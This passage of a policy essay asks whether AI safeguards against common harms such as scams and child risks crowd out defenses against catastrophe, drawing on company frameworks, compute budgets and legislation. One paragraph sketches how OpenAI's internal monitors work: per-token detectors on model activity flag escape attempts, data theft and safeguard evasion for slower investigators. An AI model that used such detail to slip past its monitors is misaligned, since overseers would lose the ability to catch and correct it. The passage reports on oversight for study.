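A company can also put catastrophes first in its policy and neglect them in practice. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how firmly OpenAI's policy binds the company's leaders. They distinguished actions the policy only allows or encourages from those it requests or demands, and found that it doesn't demand that any risk be evaluated. The chief executive appoints the safety advisers, is responsible for funding the work and can reject the advice. The board can reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues don't consider this a firm guarantee.

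Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's policy with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI prioritized evaluating three of them. Fraud, discrimination and false information were among the other 21. The policy therefore puts catastrophes before frequent harms, which is the opposite of the worry about scam teams. But they point out that OpenAI had tested two of its models for bias, false statements and prohibited content separately from the policy. A low priority in the policy doesn't mean that the company neglects a harm.

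A policy can still have an effect without a guarantee. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing many Astra workloads while others continued under stricter security, at "great cost" to the company's research. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than a month earlier, so we can't tell how much of this response was due to the framework.

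OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI says that structured safety documents should be required before any large reinforcement learning run continues, and that it is still working on rules for this.

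Other commitments have weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Anthropic's change in February 2026 is the best explained. The company had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it won't promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

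GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse. Some already take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor. Google considers the safeguards on other companies' models when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

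In all these explanations, the companies attribute the pressure on defenses against catastrophe to competition among AI developers, and none blames the cost of fighting scams or protecting children. They have little reason to admit that this cost plays a part, though they also had little reason to make up the competitive pressure.

### Staff, computing power and products

No leading AI company appears to publish how many people and how much computing power it devotes to child protection and to preventing fraud, weapons misuse and misalignment. With those figures, outsiders could see whether one area grew at the expense of another, which would settle much of the question of displacement.

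Counts of published research are a poor measure of how companies divide their effort. The review by Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar found few papers about extinction, but it covered published papers in general, and companies may keep their work on weapons filters secret. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists new protections for teenagers on October 30, 2026 and a tool for stopping AI workloads on November 9, but these announcements don't show how much effort the company put into each.

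OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring its own models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive investigators. If the company's total computing power were fixed, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units previously used for research, or a sixth of research capacity.

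This cost is large compared with that of Anthropic's newest weapons filters, which add less than 1% to running costs. But the monitors look for data theft and destructive actions as well as attempts to defeat safeguards. They could catch an agent that carelessly deletes a customer's files or one that is trying to escape. There is no obvious way to divide the cost between the two, so even an honest company might struggle to produce the breakdown outsiders want.

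The burden also fell mainly on the development of new models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, while much other work on Astra waited. This fits a rival explanation, that defenses against catastrophe compete for resources with products far more than with everyday safeguards.

The best-known case began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within a year, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Voss (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Jan Leike,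 one of the two leaders, publicly blamed pressure to release products. OpenAI disputed this.

Nobody seems to have claimed that the missing computing power went to scam filters or child protection. That favors the rival explanation, as does the New York Times report that OpenAI executives defended fast testing because they wanted to release models on time. Still, product work and everyday safeguards are hard to separate. A business won't buy a chatbot that insults its customers, so some of what a company calls product work prevents frequent harms. To rule out that everyday safeguards crowded out superalignment work, we would need to know which projects got the computing power instead.

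*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a more recent case, a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, staff who moved closer to model development might do the same work there. The change would count as crowding out only if the assessments became worse.

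### Laws on children and laws on catastrophes

Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to work on frequent harms, but nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened. According to Voss, Meta could pay as much as $17 billion under a deal proposed in August 2026 to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram encouraged compulsive use by children. The case was about social media, but AI companies can see what a similar one might cost them. If a company responds by moving staff from preventing weapons misuse to child safety, the law will have acted like a bonus for a measurable task, which Holmstrom and Milgrom predict will draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. If the company hires more people instead, the weapons team may lose nothing.

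Passing one kind of rule could also crowd out another, because legislatures have limited time and a popular law can make a problem look solved. A European amendment looks at first like an example. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, and postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Lawmakers therefore acted quickly against a common harm while delaying rules for systems they call high-risk.

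But "high-risk" in the Act mostly refers to AI in areas such as hiring, lending, education and policing, where the usual harm is an unfair decision about one person. Some of the delayed duties concern critical infrastructure, where a failure could be much worse. The rules on large-scale dangers from the most capable general models are in a separate part of the Act and have applied since August 2025. The ban and the delay passed together, but the ban can't have been the original reason for the delay. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the ban was part of the amendment, partly because technical standards weren't ready.

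California has passed laws on both common AI harms and catastrophic risks. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring the makers of companion chatbots to protect minors and respond to talk of suicide, and on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots. He signed and vetoed bills of both kinds within two years, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that one kind displaces the other.

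Some members of Congress have also taken up both causes. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. A month later they introduced another to keep AI companions away from minors. For these two senators, concern about children didn't replace concern about catastrophe, though their example is weak evidence about the other 98.

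In the United States, a more plausible route to displacement is a federal law that overrides state ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law that would override many state AI laws. The order exempted state laws on child safety but named no exemption for those on catastrophic risk. Popular support for protecting children had evidently not spread to catastrophic-risk laws like SB 53. If Congress passed a law like this, states would keep their rules on chatbots for children but might lose their rules on frontier models.

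Everyday concerns also dominated the campaigns before the November 2026 midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties discussing jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. Democrats won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although AI probably decided few races and the president would still have to sign any bill. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for roughly this result when they advised campaigners to talk about everyday harms.

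The new Congress that takes office in January 2027 will test their strategy. A law that combined protections for children with testing for weapons capabilities would be good evidence that concern about common harms can help pass rules against rare ones. A children's law that also canceled the states' rules on catastrophic risk would be the clearest case yet of safeguards against common harms displacing defenses against catastrophes.
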